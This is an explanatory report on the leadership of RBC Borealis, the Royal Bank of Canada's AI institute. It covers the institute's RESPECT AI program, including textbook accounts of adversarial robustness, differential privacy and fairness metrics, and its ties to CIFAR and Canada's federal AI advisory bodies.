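# Leadership of RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI institute

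## The institute and the people who have led it

RBC Borealis, formerly called Borealis AI, is the in-house artificial intelligence research institute of the Royal Bank of Canada (RBC), the country's largest bank. RBC opened it in Toronto in 2016 to do research in machine learning, in which programs find patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer, and to apply that research to banking. Foteini Agrafioti, an inventor and entrepreneur, co-founded the institute and has led it for most of its existence. Since February 2026 it has been part of the AI Group, a larger division of the bank led by Bruce Ross, who reports to RBC's chief executive, Dave McKay.

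### Why a bank opened a research laboratory

The institute was first called RBC Research in Machine Learning. RBC (2016) announced it on October 20, 2016, with Agrafioti as its head and space in the Banting Institute at the University of Toronto. Its staff were to publish new research with academics and help the bank's teams with business problems. Gabriel Woo, then RBC's vice-president of innovation, said the bank wanted to create jobs that would keep Canadian talent in the country.

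Agrafioti explained the reasoning more fully in a winter 2020 interview, Rotman Insights Hub's *RBC’s chief science officer on AI, bias and explainability*. She argued that banks already used statistical models to estimate risk, catch fraud and defend their networks, and that machine learning could improve on those models. She also wanted the institute to develop intellectual property that would keep RBC competitive for years. She described Canadian inventors of major AI techniques leaving for the United States, a loss that RBC had reason to care about as one of the country's largest employers. The institute then had about a hundred employees, most of them scientists with a master's degree or a doctorate.

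The business motive has lasted. In *RBC’s AI chief sounds the alarm over AI agents*, an October article for the Canadian business newsroom The Logic, Chouiekh (2026) reported that RBC had no immediate plans to sell its proprietary technologies to outside clients. The talent argument is harder to judge because neither Woo nor Agrafioti said how many researchers stayed.

In 2024 RBC merged the laboratory with the bank's data platform and architecture teams and named the combined unit RBC Borealis. The institute described the new unit as a single group for research, data science, engineering and product development. The merger made a laboratory of scientists part of a much larger engineering operation, so any figure for the institute's size depends on the year.

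### What it has helped build

Aiden is an AI-driven trading platform that RBC has used in certain asset classes since October 2020, according to Chouiekh (2026), in *RBC’s new AI chief says data will set winners apart*. NOMI Forecast, a feature of the bank's mobile app, projects a client's outgoing payments over the coming days. ATOM, short for Asynchronous Temporal Model, uses transactions from credit cards, accounts and rewards programs to help the bank decide how much credit to offer a client.

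RBC Borealis claims only to have contributed to Aiden's development. Bobby Grubert, who heads AI at the bank's investment arm, RBC Capital Markets, said in American Banker's *At RBC, Bobby Grubert is moving AI from a tool* that his division and the institute invented it together. Capital Markets has since set up its own AI team, with hubs in New York, Toronto and London, as Nivedita Balu of Reuters reported in 2025. RBC now also uses the name Aiden for generative AI tools that draft research reports and help bankers prepare for meetings, and it has given all 8,000 Capital Markets employees access to Aiden (RBC, 2026).

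ATOM is more clearly the institute's own. More than 100 of the institute's researchers worked on the model, according to Investment Executive, a Canadian trade publication, and RBC used it in 15 products and processes in 2025. ATOM is a foundation model, which means the bank trains one large model on a broad body of data and then adapts it to many tasks. Ross's case for it is that rivals can buy the same commercial models but not RBC's transaction records.

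RBC has published one result that bears on this kind of work. In October 2026 it said that machine learning had let it offer about 40 per cent more credit limit increases to Canadians with less than two years of credit history than conventional methods would have. The extra credit came to almost C$300 million. The bank measured this itself and did not specify the conventional methods, tie the result to ATOM by name or say how many of these clients later fell behind on their payments.

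### Agrafioti's path and titles

Agrafioti earned her doctorate at the University of Toronto and became known for her work in biometrics, the identification of people by their physical traits. She is an inventor of HeartID, which recognises people by their heart rhythm, and the university named her its Inventor of the Year for it in 2012. She co-founded Nymi, whose wristband used HeartID to authenticate its wearer, and was the company's chief technology officer.

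She joined RBC in May 2016, five months before the bank announced the laboratory. According to RBC Borealis, her first titles were chief science officer of the bank and co-founder and head of the institute. By 2025 she was also the bank's senior vice-president for data and AI (RBC, 2025).

Her two titles at the bank together put her in charge of data services, the platforms on which staff build machine learning models, the bank's AI products, and research and development. RBC Borealis does not specify which responsibilities belong to which title. Most likely, she led research from the start and took on data services and the platforms when she became senior vice-president, around the time of the 2024 merger.

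### Interim heads and research directors

Agrafioti's leadership of the institute was interrupted by a period under an interim head, Kathryn Hume. Hume joined in January 2019 as director of business development, and RBC Borealis (2019) announced that she would oversee the use of the institute's research within the bank. She was interim head when she recorded an episode of a machine learning podcast, Gradient Dissent's *Kathryn Hume* (2021), but had moved to a vice-presidency in RBC's digital investments technology by the time it came out on December 16, 2021. She later became chief technology officer of Tangerine Bank, according to *Kathryn Hume*, a biography from the Vector Institute, the Toronto AI research centre.

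Alex LaPlante was interim head in 2023. She has a doctorate in operations research and had earlier led the institute's business development and product management teams, according to Vector Institute's *Alex LaPlante*. Her term appears to have ended before the end of that year, because *Industry leaders gather for CIFAR + RBC Generative AI Leadership Forum* (Brooks, 2023), an account of a November event, names Agrafioti as head. LaPlante later became chief operating officer of RBC's technology and operations division and then vice-president for cash management technology, according to University of Calgary's *Alex LaPlante*. In 2025 she also joined a federal AI task force.

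Both interim heads came from the commercial side of the institute and then took technology jobs elsewhere in the bank. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that RBC saw the role as a management job and left the direction of research to others.

Greg Mori is the best documented of those others. He is a professor at Simon Fraser University who works on computer vision, which trains computers to interpret images. He became research director of the institute's new Vancouver laboratory in April 2018 and kept his university post, according to Simon Fraser University's *Borealis AI appoints computing science professor to lead BC expansion* (2018). Leonid Sigal of the University of British Columbia joined him as academic adviser. By 2023 RBC Borealis listed Mori as senior director of research, the latest firm evidence of who directs the institute's science. Mori and Bob Blainey now hold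 the title of RBC Fellow. They teach a one-day AI course for senior executives and board members with Agrafioti, according to RBC's *Preparing our workforce for a future with AI*.

In other cities, the institute recruited professors. RBC (2017) announced a laboratory in Edmonton that January and appointed Richard Sutton as head academic adviser. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Jackie Cheung of McGill University became the adviser in Montreal, according to the Montreal Gazette's *RBC eyes AI opportunities in Montreal as the banking market changes*. Borealis AI (2018) announced that February that Pascal Poupart of the University of Waterloo and Marcus Brubaker of York University were joining as senior researchers. Eirene Seiradaki, who had joined RBC in 2016 after almost two decades in academia, led academic partnerships and was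 the contact for professors and students.

### The AI Group and the head's place in the bank

In February 2026 RBC put AI under a single member of its top management. Ross, a former IBM executive who had run the bank's technology and operations for 12 years, became Group Head, AI, reporting directly to McKay. Naim Kazmi took over Ross's old division. According to RBC's release, which the trade outlet DMN carried, the new AI Group would turn early projects into products that clients use at scale, continue research into generative AI and AI agents, and maintain the bank's expertise in responsible AI and regulation. Ross is also responsible for AI architecture, tooling, data platforms, partnerships and governance, according to RBC's *Bruce Ross* (2026), and he is one of 12 executives who set the bank's overall strategy.

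RBC mentioned neither the institute nor Agrafioti in that release. It was Chouiekh who reported, in March, that the AI Group had absorbed Borealis.

Ross's responsibilities overlap heavily with Agrafioti's. Both cover data platforms, tools for building models, and turning research into products. The institute's head works inside a group that someone else runs, with at least one executive between her and McKay. It is less certain whether she lost standing, because RBC did not say whom she had reported to before, and the institute gained a sponsor in senior management whose whole job is AI.

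The bank's choice of spokespeople has changed. In 2025, when RBC publicised its place in an international ranking, it quoted McKay and Agrafioti. In October 2026, it quoted McKay, Ross and Kazmi on the same ranking, and later that month Ross gave The Logic the bank's view on AI agents.

The latest evidence of who heads RBC Borealis dates from August 27, 2026, when the institute's website still carried Agrafioti's profile. The profile listed her two bank titles in the present tense and described the headship as a post she took up when she joined in 2016. This is good evidence that she was still the bank's senior scientist in late August, but weaker evidence that she still ran the institute day to day, and it doesn't establish who runs it in December.

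Ross's job came with a financial target. At RBC's investor day in March 2025, McKay said the bank expected AI to generate C$700 million to C$1 billion in "enterprise value" by 2027. That term usually means the value of a whole company, but Ross described the target more clearly to Investment Executive as a net benefit of that size, on a run-rate basis, by the end of 2027. A run rate is a yearly pace measured at one moment, so RBC could meet the target by reaching that pace late in 2027 without having earned the full amount in any year. For comparison, the bank spends more than C$5 billion a year on technology.

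Ross told Chouiekh that RBC does not split the target between savings and new revenue, and that its finance teams audit the gains before the bank discloses them. In October he was still confident of reaching the target but declined to say how much AI had brought in so far, so outsiders cannot tell whether the bank is on course. TD Bank, a Toronto rival, has been more open. It generated C$195 million from AI in the first nine months of its 2026 fiscal year, according to Evident figures in *TD cracks global top 10 for AI again* (Chouiekh, 2026).

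### How outsiders measure it

Evident, a London firm that benchmarks AI in banking, scores 50 banks on talent, innovation, leadership and transparency. In October 2026 it ranked RBC third, behind JPMorgan and Capital One, and TD tenth. RBC came second for leadership and eighth for talent. The ranking covers the whole bank, so any credit to the institute is indirect. However, Evident's managing director of banking cited the founding of Borealis as an example of the early investment that helped North American lenders.

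RBC headlined its October release with third place in Evident's index "for fifth straight year", while Chouiekh wrote in The Logic that RBC had held third place for the third consecutive year. RBC had claimed a third straight year among the top three in 2024 and a fourth in 2025, so its count of five refers to top-three finishes, which the headline overstates as third places. The five finishes also span less than five years. Evident first issued the index in January 2023, so five results by October 2026 require two editions in one calendar year.

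RBC looks less dominant in research staff. TD employs roughly 100 AI researchers, about double RBC's count, according to the 2025 Evident research report that Chouiekh cited in March 2026. That implies about 50 at RBC, but the bank claims more than 100 PhD scientists. Both figures can be right if Evident leaves out people with doctorates who build products. Headcount is also a weak guide to rank, since TD stood 13th in the 2025 index despite its larger research staff.

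RBC's own patent counts are hard to compare for a similar reason. In 2025, RBC reported that it had filed over 1,000 patents, a fifth of them for AI, or a little over 200. In the release on the AI Group, it reported more than 1,200 filings since 2019, with 635 related to AI. The AI total rose by about 400, far more than the overall total, so RBC must have changed what it counts as an AI patent.

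## What RESPECT AI means by responsible AI

RESPECT AI is a public website where RBC Borealis offers research code, tutorials, academic papers and lectures about building AI responsibly. The institute launched it on October 1, 2020. The name stands for Responsible, Ethical, Safe, Private, Equitable and Compliant Technology, and the program covers robustness, data privacy, fairness, model governance and explainability. In the launch release, RBC's *New survey shows that businesses want to practice more ethical AI* (2020), Agrafioti argued that many companies and developers lacked the resources to use AI safely and ethically.

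RBC offered the material as-is, with no warranty, and accepted no liability for damage from its use. It also said that it had not designed the code for commercial use, but the licence for at least one tool allows such use. The institute released AdverTorch, the program's best-known software, under the LGPL, an open-source licence.

### The survey behind the launch

RBC announced the program alongside a survey it had commissioned from the research firm Maru/Matchbox. The survey, conducted in September 2020, covered 622 owners and senior decision-makers at Canadian businesses, with a particular focus on small and midsized firms. In it, 93 per cent reported barriers to ethical AI, mainly cost, time and lack of understanding. Among firms already using AI or analytics, 77 per cent agreed that ethical AI was important, but only 53 per cent had someone responsible for it. Only 23 per cent of businesses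 could fully explain their AI models' decisions. Some 88 per cent believed their organisation had bias, and 44 per cent did not understand the challenges that bias presents in AI.

The survey's respondents came mainly from a commercial business panel, not a random sample. RBC did not say how many of the 622 used AI, so the size of the group behind the 53 per cent figure is unknown. RBC also paid for the survey while it was launching a program to address the problem being measured. The results are fair evidence of what smaller Canadian firms thought in 2020, but poor evidence about large banks or about anyone today. RBC Borealis still displayed some of the results, undated, on the program's main page in August 2026.

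### Robustness

RBC defines robustness as an AI system's ability to defend against adversarial attacks, in which someone makes a small change to an input so that the model gets the answer wrong. RBC Borealis illustrates this with a photograph of a panda that a neural network classifies as a bucket after changes too slight for a person to notice. The institute expects real attacks wherever attackers stand to gain, for instance on systems that detect fraud or check identity.

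An invented loan model shows the arithmetic. Suppose the model multiplies three inputs by weights of 0.5, -0.8 and 0.3, adds the results, and approves anyone who scores at least 0.50. An attacker can alter each input by at most 0.1. The best attack raises the two inputs with positive weights and lowers the one with a negative weight, so that every change pushes the score up:

0.1 × (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.3) = 0.16

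An applicant with a score of 0.40 would reach 0.56 and get the loan. In a model with thousands of inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph, far smaller changes to each one can add up to the same effect.

AdverTorch lets researchers run this kind of attack on much more complicated models. Its simplest method, the fast gradient sign attack, works out how the model's error would respond to a change in each input and then moves every input by one small step in the direction that increases the error. In symbols, the altered input is

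x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

where x is the original input, ε is the size of the step and L is the model's error. Projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, takes many smaller steps and pulls back any change that goes over the limit. AdverTorch also contains defences. Some filter an input before it reaches the model. In adversarial training, a developer generates attacks while the model is still learning and trains it to answer them correctly.

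The institute began this work in 2017 because the existing tools did not suit it. CleverHans ran only on TensorFlow, but the institute's researchers preferred PyTorch, a rival framework. Foolbox was slow because it attacked images one at a time. *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) presented the institute's alternative, and by the 2020 launch RBC counted more than 1,000 downloads a month.

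The institute appears to have stopped maintaining AdverTorch. Ecosyste.ms' *A Toolbox for Adversarial Robustness Research*, a May 2025 record in an index of open-source software, lists 27 open issues and dates the last code change to September 14, 2023. The code may have been updated since that record, but the developers wrote it for Python 3.6 and PyTorch 1.0, both long out of date. The project's own description, Borealis AI's *AdverTorch*, lists two attacks that fail their tests, though it also calls the library "still under active development". The institute still offered AdverTorch on its website in September 2026. A researcher could learn the classic attacks from it, but a bank shouldn't rely on it to test a current system.

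### Data privacy

Data privacy deals with what someone can learn from a model, or from a published data set, about the people whose records went into it. RESPECT AI's main tool for privacy is software that makes synthetic data, meaning artificial records that follow the statistical patterns of real ones. Researchers can study those patterns without handling any client's file.

Synthetic data is not private by default, because a program that generates it can memorise real records and reproduce them. The institute's toolbox therefore implements five generative models that can meet a stricter standard, differential privacy, according to RBC Borealis' *Open source*. A randomised procedure M is differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ by one person's record, and for any set of possible results S,

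Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (a different quantity from the step size above) sets the strength of the guarantee. If ε is 0.1, including one client's data can make any result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely, so an observer learns very little about whether that client was in the data. A smaller ε protects people better but requires more random noise, which makes the data less useful. Many practical methods allow a small probability that the guarantee fails.

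The institute's newer privacy work looks at how organisations can learn from each other's data without sharing it. A 2025 paper by Mazzone and colleagues, on RBC Borealis's publications list, covers private clustering (grouping similar records) when the parties hold different information about the same people. RBC Borealis's *Detecting Mule Account Fraud with Federated Learning* describes a project with the Vector Institute on mule accounts, which criminals use to move illicit money. In federated learning, each participant trains a shared model on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the model. This suits detecting fraud that crosses several banks, since no single bank has a full record of it.

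### Fairness

A model can resist attacks and protect everyone's data while still treating one group of clients worse than another. RBC describes fairness as the ability to mitigate bias in AI models, and for this area the hub offered technical tutorials and guidance for organisations. The definition leaves open what counts as bias, and common measures can disagree about the same set of decisions. Here is a second invented loan model, with made-up numbers for two groups:

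| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Approved | 60 | 45 |
| Would repay | 70 | 50 |
| Would repay and approved | 56 | 40 |

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups. The model fails this test because its rates are 60 and 45 per cent. It does meet equal opportunity, which requires that good borrowers have the same chance of approval in each group. It approves 80 per cent of good borrowers in both groups (56 of 70 in group A and 40 of 50 in group B).

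The bank could close the 15-point gap by approving 15 more people in group B, but at least five of them would default, because only 10 good borrowers there are still without a loan. It could instead approve 15 fewer people in group A, but then at least 11 good borrowers would be refused loans. Equal opportunity has a weakness too, because a lender never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it has to estimate the number that the test depends on. A bank that claims to be fair should therefore name its measure. On its website, RBC commits to testing its AI systems for fairness but doesn't name a measure.

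The closest thing to a published result is the newcomer credit figure that RBC released in October 2026. For clients with short credit histories, machine learning led to about 40 per cent more limit increases than older methods. This is encouraging because lenders have little information about such clients, and a method that finds more of the good borrowers among them would help both lenders and clients. But the figure doesn't measure demographic parity or equal opportunity, which compare two groups under one method, because RBC compared two methods for a single group.

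Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the old method gave increases to 100 of 1,000 newcomers and 300 of 1,000 established clients, and that machine learning raised both by 40 per cent, to 140 and 420. The bank could report the same gain for newcomers even though the gap between the groups had grown from 20 percentage points to 28. To show demographic parity, RBC would have to publish the rate for established clients as well. To show equal opportunity, it would also need repayment data for both groups. The figure also leaves out people whom the bank refused credit, since only someone who has a credit limit can get an increase.

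### Model governance

Developers can test a model for robustness, privacy and fairness. Model governance covers who in an organisation approves a model, who monitors it in use, and who answers for it when it fails. RBC associates governance with accountability and reliability. At the launch, it offered expert interviews and guidance on governance, but no code.

Interviews still make up much of the hub. Guests have included Abhishek Gupta of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute on governance, the lawyer Carole Piovesan on regulation and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio on the risks of AI. The interviews are useful introductions but not bank policy. *Making machines think more like humans with Prof. Yoshua Bengio*, for example, includes a notice that an interviewee's views do not necessarily reflect the position of RBC Borealis or RBC.

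Outside the hub, the institute has released software that is more practical for this purpose. LiteTracer gives each experiment an identifier so a developer can trace a result to the exact state of the project that produced it. A newer package, samesame, helps monitor models by comparing a model's scores on two sets of data, such as the training data and this month's applicants. It tests first whether the scores differ and then whether they have moved in a harmful direction. According to the *samesame* page on PyPI, one of the package's guides covers monitoring predicted credit risk.

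The package uses permutation tests, which pool the two sets of scores, randomly reassign them to the sets many times, and check how often the new sets differ by at least as much as the original ones. If that rarely happens, the data has probably shifted. For credit risk, the test needs only the model's predictions, so a bank can get a warning before any borrower has had time to default. Someone still has to decide how to respond to the warning, because software can't handle that part of governance.

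### Explainability

Model governance determines who is accountable for a decision, and explainability lets that person give the reasons for it. RBC defines explainability as understanding how a machine learning algorithm learns and makes decisions. The hub's two main tutorials sort the methods by what they explain. A local explanation covers one decision, such as a refused loan, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves overall. A developer can also build a proxy, a simpler model that imitates the complicated one, or start with a model that people can understand directly.

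Counterfactual explanations have become a theme of the institute's research. They tell a person what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In the invented three-input loan model, the applicant with a score of 0.40 needed another 0.10. Raising the first input by 0.2 would have been enough, because 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The arithmetic is nearly the same as in the attack on that model, but the applicant wants a meaningful change that should affect the result, such as paying down a debt, rather than a trivial one that should not.

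Two of the institute's 2025 papers deal with counterfactuals. One of them, by Reddy, Chen and Hajimirsadeghi, applies them to financial predictions. In another paper on RBC Borealis's list, Dey and colleagues argue that explaining a neural network one neuron at a time makes the explanation less complete and harder to interpret.

### The hub since 2024

Very little of this newer work has reached RESPECT AI. The program's main page, RBC Borealis' *Advancing responsible AI adoption*, had the same text in August 2026 as in November 2024, with the same interviews, tutorials and tools. The institute may have added material elsewhere on its site without linking to it from the main page. Still, a visitor in 2026 would have found a good introduction to the questions of 2020 to 2024 but no guidance on AI agents, which are part of the job of the bank's new AI Group.

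RBC Borealis has continued this research, but unevenly. Of the 12 papers from 2025 on its list, several concern explainability and one concerns privacy. The papers with robustness in their titles cover noisy or difficult data, not deliberate attacks, and no title mentions fairness or bias. Titles are a crude guide to content, but these suggest that the institute now does more research on explaining decisions than on comparing how those decisions treat different groups.

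### How far the program binds the bank

RBC created RESPECT AI for people outside the bank, and at the launch it did not promise to apply the program's five areas to its own models. Investors pressed it on that point. Federated Hermes' *Royal Bank of Canada case study* (2023) describes the investment manager's three years of talks with the bank. In the third quarter of 2020, the firm asked RBC to consider publishing its AI principles and making one director responsible for AI. When they met in early 2021, RBC had published principles on the institute's website but not on its own. It also had an internal white paper on the principles, and its staff were preparing an AI risk profile for the board.

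A shareholder proposal prompted RBC to state the principles. For the bank's 2023 annual meeting, MÉDAC, a Quebec shareholders' group, proposed that the board review the mandates of its governance and risk committees to include AI ethics. MÉDAC cited biased data, models too opaque to explain, and algorithms that fail in unfamiliar situations. The group withdrew the proposal before a vote, and RBC printed it with the board's reply in that year's shareholder circular.

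In the reply, the board listed five principles: RBC undertakes to respect privacy, defend against security risks, be transparent and accountable for its decisions, commit to fairness, and promote positive outcomes for clients, the community, employees and the business. The board also promised to describe its AI oversight more precisely in the next annual report. It did not promise to change either committee's mandate, although RBC had amended the governance committee's mandate in 2022 after an earlier MÉDAC proposal on corporate purpose.

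Federated Hermes had a similar result. In June 2023 it met a senior risk executive and the institute's interim head, a post that Alex LaPlante held that year. RBC told it that no single board member oversees AI and that the bank relies on the expertise of all its directors. This was not what Federated Hermes had asked for, so it was generous to judge its request "substantially met". There is a case for RBC's approach, since the other directors might pay less attention to AI if one were designated to oversee it.

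The bank has since rearranged its principles. By January 2026, RBC grouped them on its website under four headings, which match the program's five areas only in part:

| RESPECT AI area, 2020 | Board's principle, 2023 | RBC's website, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Defend against security risks | Privacy and security |
| Data privacy | Respect privacy | Privacy and security |
| Fairness | Commit to fairness | Fairness |
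| Model governance | Be transparent and accountable | Accountability |
| Explainability | Be transparent and accountable | Transparency and responsible disclosure |
| No equivalent | Promote positive outcomes | No separate heading |

Coverage of robustness has shrunk the most. The website's text on privacy and security covers the handling and protection of data but does not mention attacks on models. On explainability, RBC makes a mild commitment to "seek to provide relevant information" so that people can understand the factors behind a decision. The wording is firmest on accountability, where RBC requires every AI system to meet standards for testing, validation and monitoring.

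Two bodies inside the bank are supposed to put the principles into practice. One of them, the Responsible AI Centre of Excellence, began as an internal group meant to advise business lines, according to RBC. By November 2024, RBC Borealis was describing it as the bank's AI committee, overseeing how the whole organisation implements responsible AI. The centre's role appears to have grown, but it is unclear from either description whether it can stop a business line from using a model.

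Unlike a public website, RBC's model risk function can bind the bank. It is independent of the teams that build the models, and the board told shareholders in 2023 that models are subject to the function's validation and approval. Banking regulators also have rules for this check. The board did not disclose which measure of fairness the function applies or how often it rejects a model.

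## Ties to Canadian AI institutes and federal advisory bodies

RBC has given money to CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that has led the federal government's Pan-Canadian AI Strategy since 2017. RBC Borealis works on research with the three national institutes at the centre of that strategy: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. People from the bank have also advised the federal government on AI, although none appears to hold a federal advisory seat now.

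### Gifts to CIFAR

The RBC Foundation, the bank's charitable arm, promised CIFAR C$1 million over three years for work on ethical AI. McKay announced the gift at the opening of RBC Borealis's Montreal laboratory. RBC Borealis published the terms without a date, but the announcement was probably in 2018, when CIFAR says it began working with the institute.

Some of the money was for CIFAR's Catalyst Grants, which pay up to C$100,000 a year for two years to researchers who team up on new areas of AI. Two of the grants had to cover subjects such as privacy, accountability, transparency and bias. The gift was also meant to pay for workshops on AI in fields such as public health and energy, and for training in AI's social effects.

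RBC and its foundation gave a further C$2 million on March 29, 2022, according to CIFAR's *RBC Foundation supports a more inclusive future in artificial intelligence* (2022). The gift created a fund to recruit, retain, train and mentor researchers from a wider range of backgrounds. Part of the money supports environmental research rather than AI. Agrafioti argued that a more diverse field is critical to making models fair. A more varied team may well notice problems that others miss, but the models still need to be tested.

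Neither announcement included a numerical target, and neither RBC nor CIFAR appears to have published results, such as how many researchers the fund has recruited.

In return for the first gift, or at least alongside it, RBC Borealis was to advise CIFAR on parts of the national strategy, with a focus on ethics. That gave a company access to people who were shaping AI policy. It is unlikely to have given RBC financial leverage, because C$3 million is small beside CIFAR's federal funding. The 2021 federal budget alone proposed about C$210 million for CIFAR and the programs it delivers, according to ISED's *Annual report 2020–21*. (ISED is Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal innovation department.)

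RBC says it invests in research and talent through the Vector Institute and CIFAR, but it does not give an amount.

### Research partners and students

Seiradaki, who leads research partnerships, has set up agreements with the three national institutes, MIT and at least seven other universities, according to RBC Borealis. The other universities include Toronto, Waterloo, McGill, Alberta, British Columbia and Simon Fraser. RBC Borealis doesn't say how many projects or researchers these partnerships involve.

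RBC and Vector both seem to benefit from their project on mule accounts. Vector is a neutral institute, so it can probably bring rival banks together more easily than RBC could, and its researchers get a practical banking problem to work on.

Seiradaki also started Let's SOLVE it, a program in which undergraduates use machine learning on problems in their own communities. It encourages applications from groups underrepresented in AI. In 2022 it joined CIFAR's national training programs, which gave CIFAR a ready-made undergraduate course and RBC Borealis a way to meet students early. RBC Borealis has not said how many students have completed the program or gone on to work for the bank.

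The AI4Good Lab is a summer program for women in AI that began in Montreal in 2017. In 2020, RBC Borealis provided mentoring, career advice and online workshops for the program's 30 participants, who spent seven weeks studying machine learning and then building a prototype to address a social problem (RBC Borealis, 2020). The program had 110 participants and alumni by its fourth year, but RBC Borealis deserves only part of the credit because there were other backers.

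RBC has disclosed more about the terms of its partnership with MIT than about those with Vector, Mila or Amii. It took a three-year membership in FinTechAI@CSAIL, a finance program at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, but did not publish the fee. Members get early access to research, take part in executive boards and pilot projects, and can recruit graduate students. RBC and MIT also planned joint research on explainability, bias and the safety of large language models. Mori manages the relationship.

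In the MIT announcement, RBC said RBC Borealis had about 600 employees, including more than 50 researchers with doctorates. The number of researchers is close to the roughly 50 AI researchers implied by Evident's 2025 figures for the bank.

### The Advisory Council on AI

On May 14, 2019, the Government of Canada created the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence and named Agrafioti co-chair with Bengio, the scientific director of Mila (Government of Canada, 2019). The council was to advise on how to build on Canada's strengths in AI, share the economic gains and keep the technology in line with Canadian values. Five of its 15 members came from business. Sutton, whom RBC had chosen in 2017 to advise its Edmonton laboratory, was also a member.

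The council's first priority was to turn Canadian research into products and growth, and Agrafioti co-chaired the working group on this too. Seven of the group's 11 members came from business. In ISED's *Commercialization Working Group Final Report February 2020* (2020), the group asked for longer funding for the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, affordable computing power for smaller companies and better access to data. It also wanted the law to recognise industry standards and codes of practice, so that companies could cite them as evidence of due diligence.

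The proposal on standards would help a company like RBC. The group argued that it would encourage firms to adopt ethical standards and make the rules more predictable. However, it would also let industry help write the standards it has to meet. The full council was more cautious, advising that standards alone would not win the public's trust in ethical AI and that laws and regulations were also essential, according to ISED's *Annual report 2019–20*. In February 2020, the council also gave the federal privacy commissioner feedback on a proposed right to an explanation of automated decisions, which would matter to any bank that uses models to approve credit.

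The government seems to have adopted some of the working group's advice in its 2021 budget. It proposed about C$440 million over ten years to renew the strategy, including C$185 million for commercialisation and C$40 million for computing at the three national institutes. ISED linked several of these investments to the group's recommendations and called its advice critical. This account is generous, since ISED supports the council and the government might have renewed the strategy anyway. Still, it is the strongest evidence that the head of RBC Borealis influenced federal AI policy.

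Some of the council's work was less commercial. In November 2020 it surveyed more than 1,200 adults, and over two-thirds said that AI could harm society. The following spring it held online workshops with more than 430 people. Agrafioti's part in this work is unclear, because the annual reports rarely attribute views or work to individual members.

### When Agrafioti's role ended

The government has not given a date for Agrafioti's departure. It renewed the council in November 2021, according to ISED's *Meeting summaries*. If it reappointed her for two years, her term would have ended in November 2023, when the deputy minister thanked members for their work throughout the term. But the University of Toronto's *Foteini Agrafioti (ECE MASc 0T7, PhD 1T1)* (2024), a conference biography last updated in November 2024, still listed her as co-chair. She may have kept the title while the council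 was inactive, or the biography may have been out of date.

Her term had ended by March 6, 2025, when the government announced a new membership led by Diane Gutiw of the consulting firm CGI and Olivier Blais of the AI company Moov AI (Government of Canada, *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence*, 2025). Bengio became chair of a separate group on AI safety.

RBC Borealis's profile of Agrafioti still called her co-chair on August 27, 2026. The government's list, ISED's *Member biographies*, included neither her nor anyone else from RBC in May 2026, and it was the same in August. The government's list is more reliable because the government appoints the members. The profile is also weaker evidence of who runs RBC Borealis, since the institute left an old title in place for more than a year.

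### LaPlante and the national strategy

In September 2025, the federal government appointed an AI Strategy Task Force to help shape a new national strategy. LaPlante, by then in RBC's cash management technology business, joined its education and skills group. RBC said the task force had 26 members and that RBC was the only Canadian financial institution represented. The task force later grew to 28 members.

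LaPlante recommended a national framework for teaching AI from kindergarten to Grade 12, AI content across undergraduate degrees, and more master's programs with links to industry, according to BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force*. She also proposed a national system of micro-credentials (short qualifications in a particular skill) and centres of excellence in fields including health, justice and financial services. She suggested an "AI Transition Fund" to offer bursaries and tax credits to workers displaced by AI.

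The government launched the strategy, AI for All, on June 4, 2026. The Public Policy Forum, a think tank, noted that education and training are central to the strategy's second pillar, "Empowering Canadians". Its National AI Literacy Initiative is to reach one million post-secondary students and train more than 3,000 educators, according to Immigration2Canada (2026), an immigration website. Member of Parliament Patricia Lattanzio (2026) said the strategy also promises up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and work placements for young people.

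These measures overlap with LaPlante's ideas on schools and universities. Her transition fund would go further by paying people to retrain after AI had affected their jobs. There is little reason to credit her alone for the overlap. Gutiw, who also sat on the task force, had asked for a funded national literacy strategy, and other members wanted more training for workers and Indigenous communities.

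The task force finished its work after the launch. On October 2, 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed a 13-member National Council on Artificial Intelligence to advise on how the strategy should develop (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). No one from RBC is on it. Its only member from a bank's leadership is Louis Vachon, the former head of National Bank of Canada, based on the affiliations listed in Riehl's *Federal government launches new national AI council* (2026). The older Advisory Council continues alongside the new one.

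### Whether companies have too much influence

Bodies like these give companies an early say in rules and spending that affect them. An open letter from civil society groups criticised the number of industry players on the task force, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*. Teresa Scassa, a University of Ottawa law professor who served on the 2019 council with Agrafioti, argued in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the task force had too little expertise in governance and regulation, and that the strategy therefore seemed likely to cover everything except those subjects. She also argued that a one-month public consultation favoured groups with time and resources.

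The task force's advice gives some support to these concerns. Hemmadi reports in *Ottawa advised to choose champions and spend big to build AI industry* that members called for billions of dollars in new programs and for changes in how the government buys from AI firms. Patrick Pichette, then a partner at the investment firm Inovia Capital, urged the government to back national champions such as Cohere, in which Inovia had invested.

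LaPlante's submission is a milder case. RBC could benefit from a centre of excellence in financial services and from more graduates with industry experience, but most of her proposals would help students and workers even if they never dealt with the bank.

People in industry reply that the government needs advice from people who have put AI to use. Nicole Janssen, co-chief executive of the AI company AltaML, joined the Advisory Council in 2025, when the government added more business members. In *Ottawa shakes up AI advisory group with star researchers and big companies* (Hemmadi, 2025), she said that Canada was failing to capture the opportunity in AI and that pressure to move quickly would likely come from industry. Her company sells AI, so she has an interest in that argument too. LaPlante made a similar case for RBC, saying that its years of investment could help Canada commercialise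 AI responsibly.

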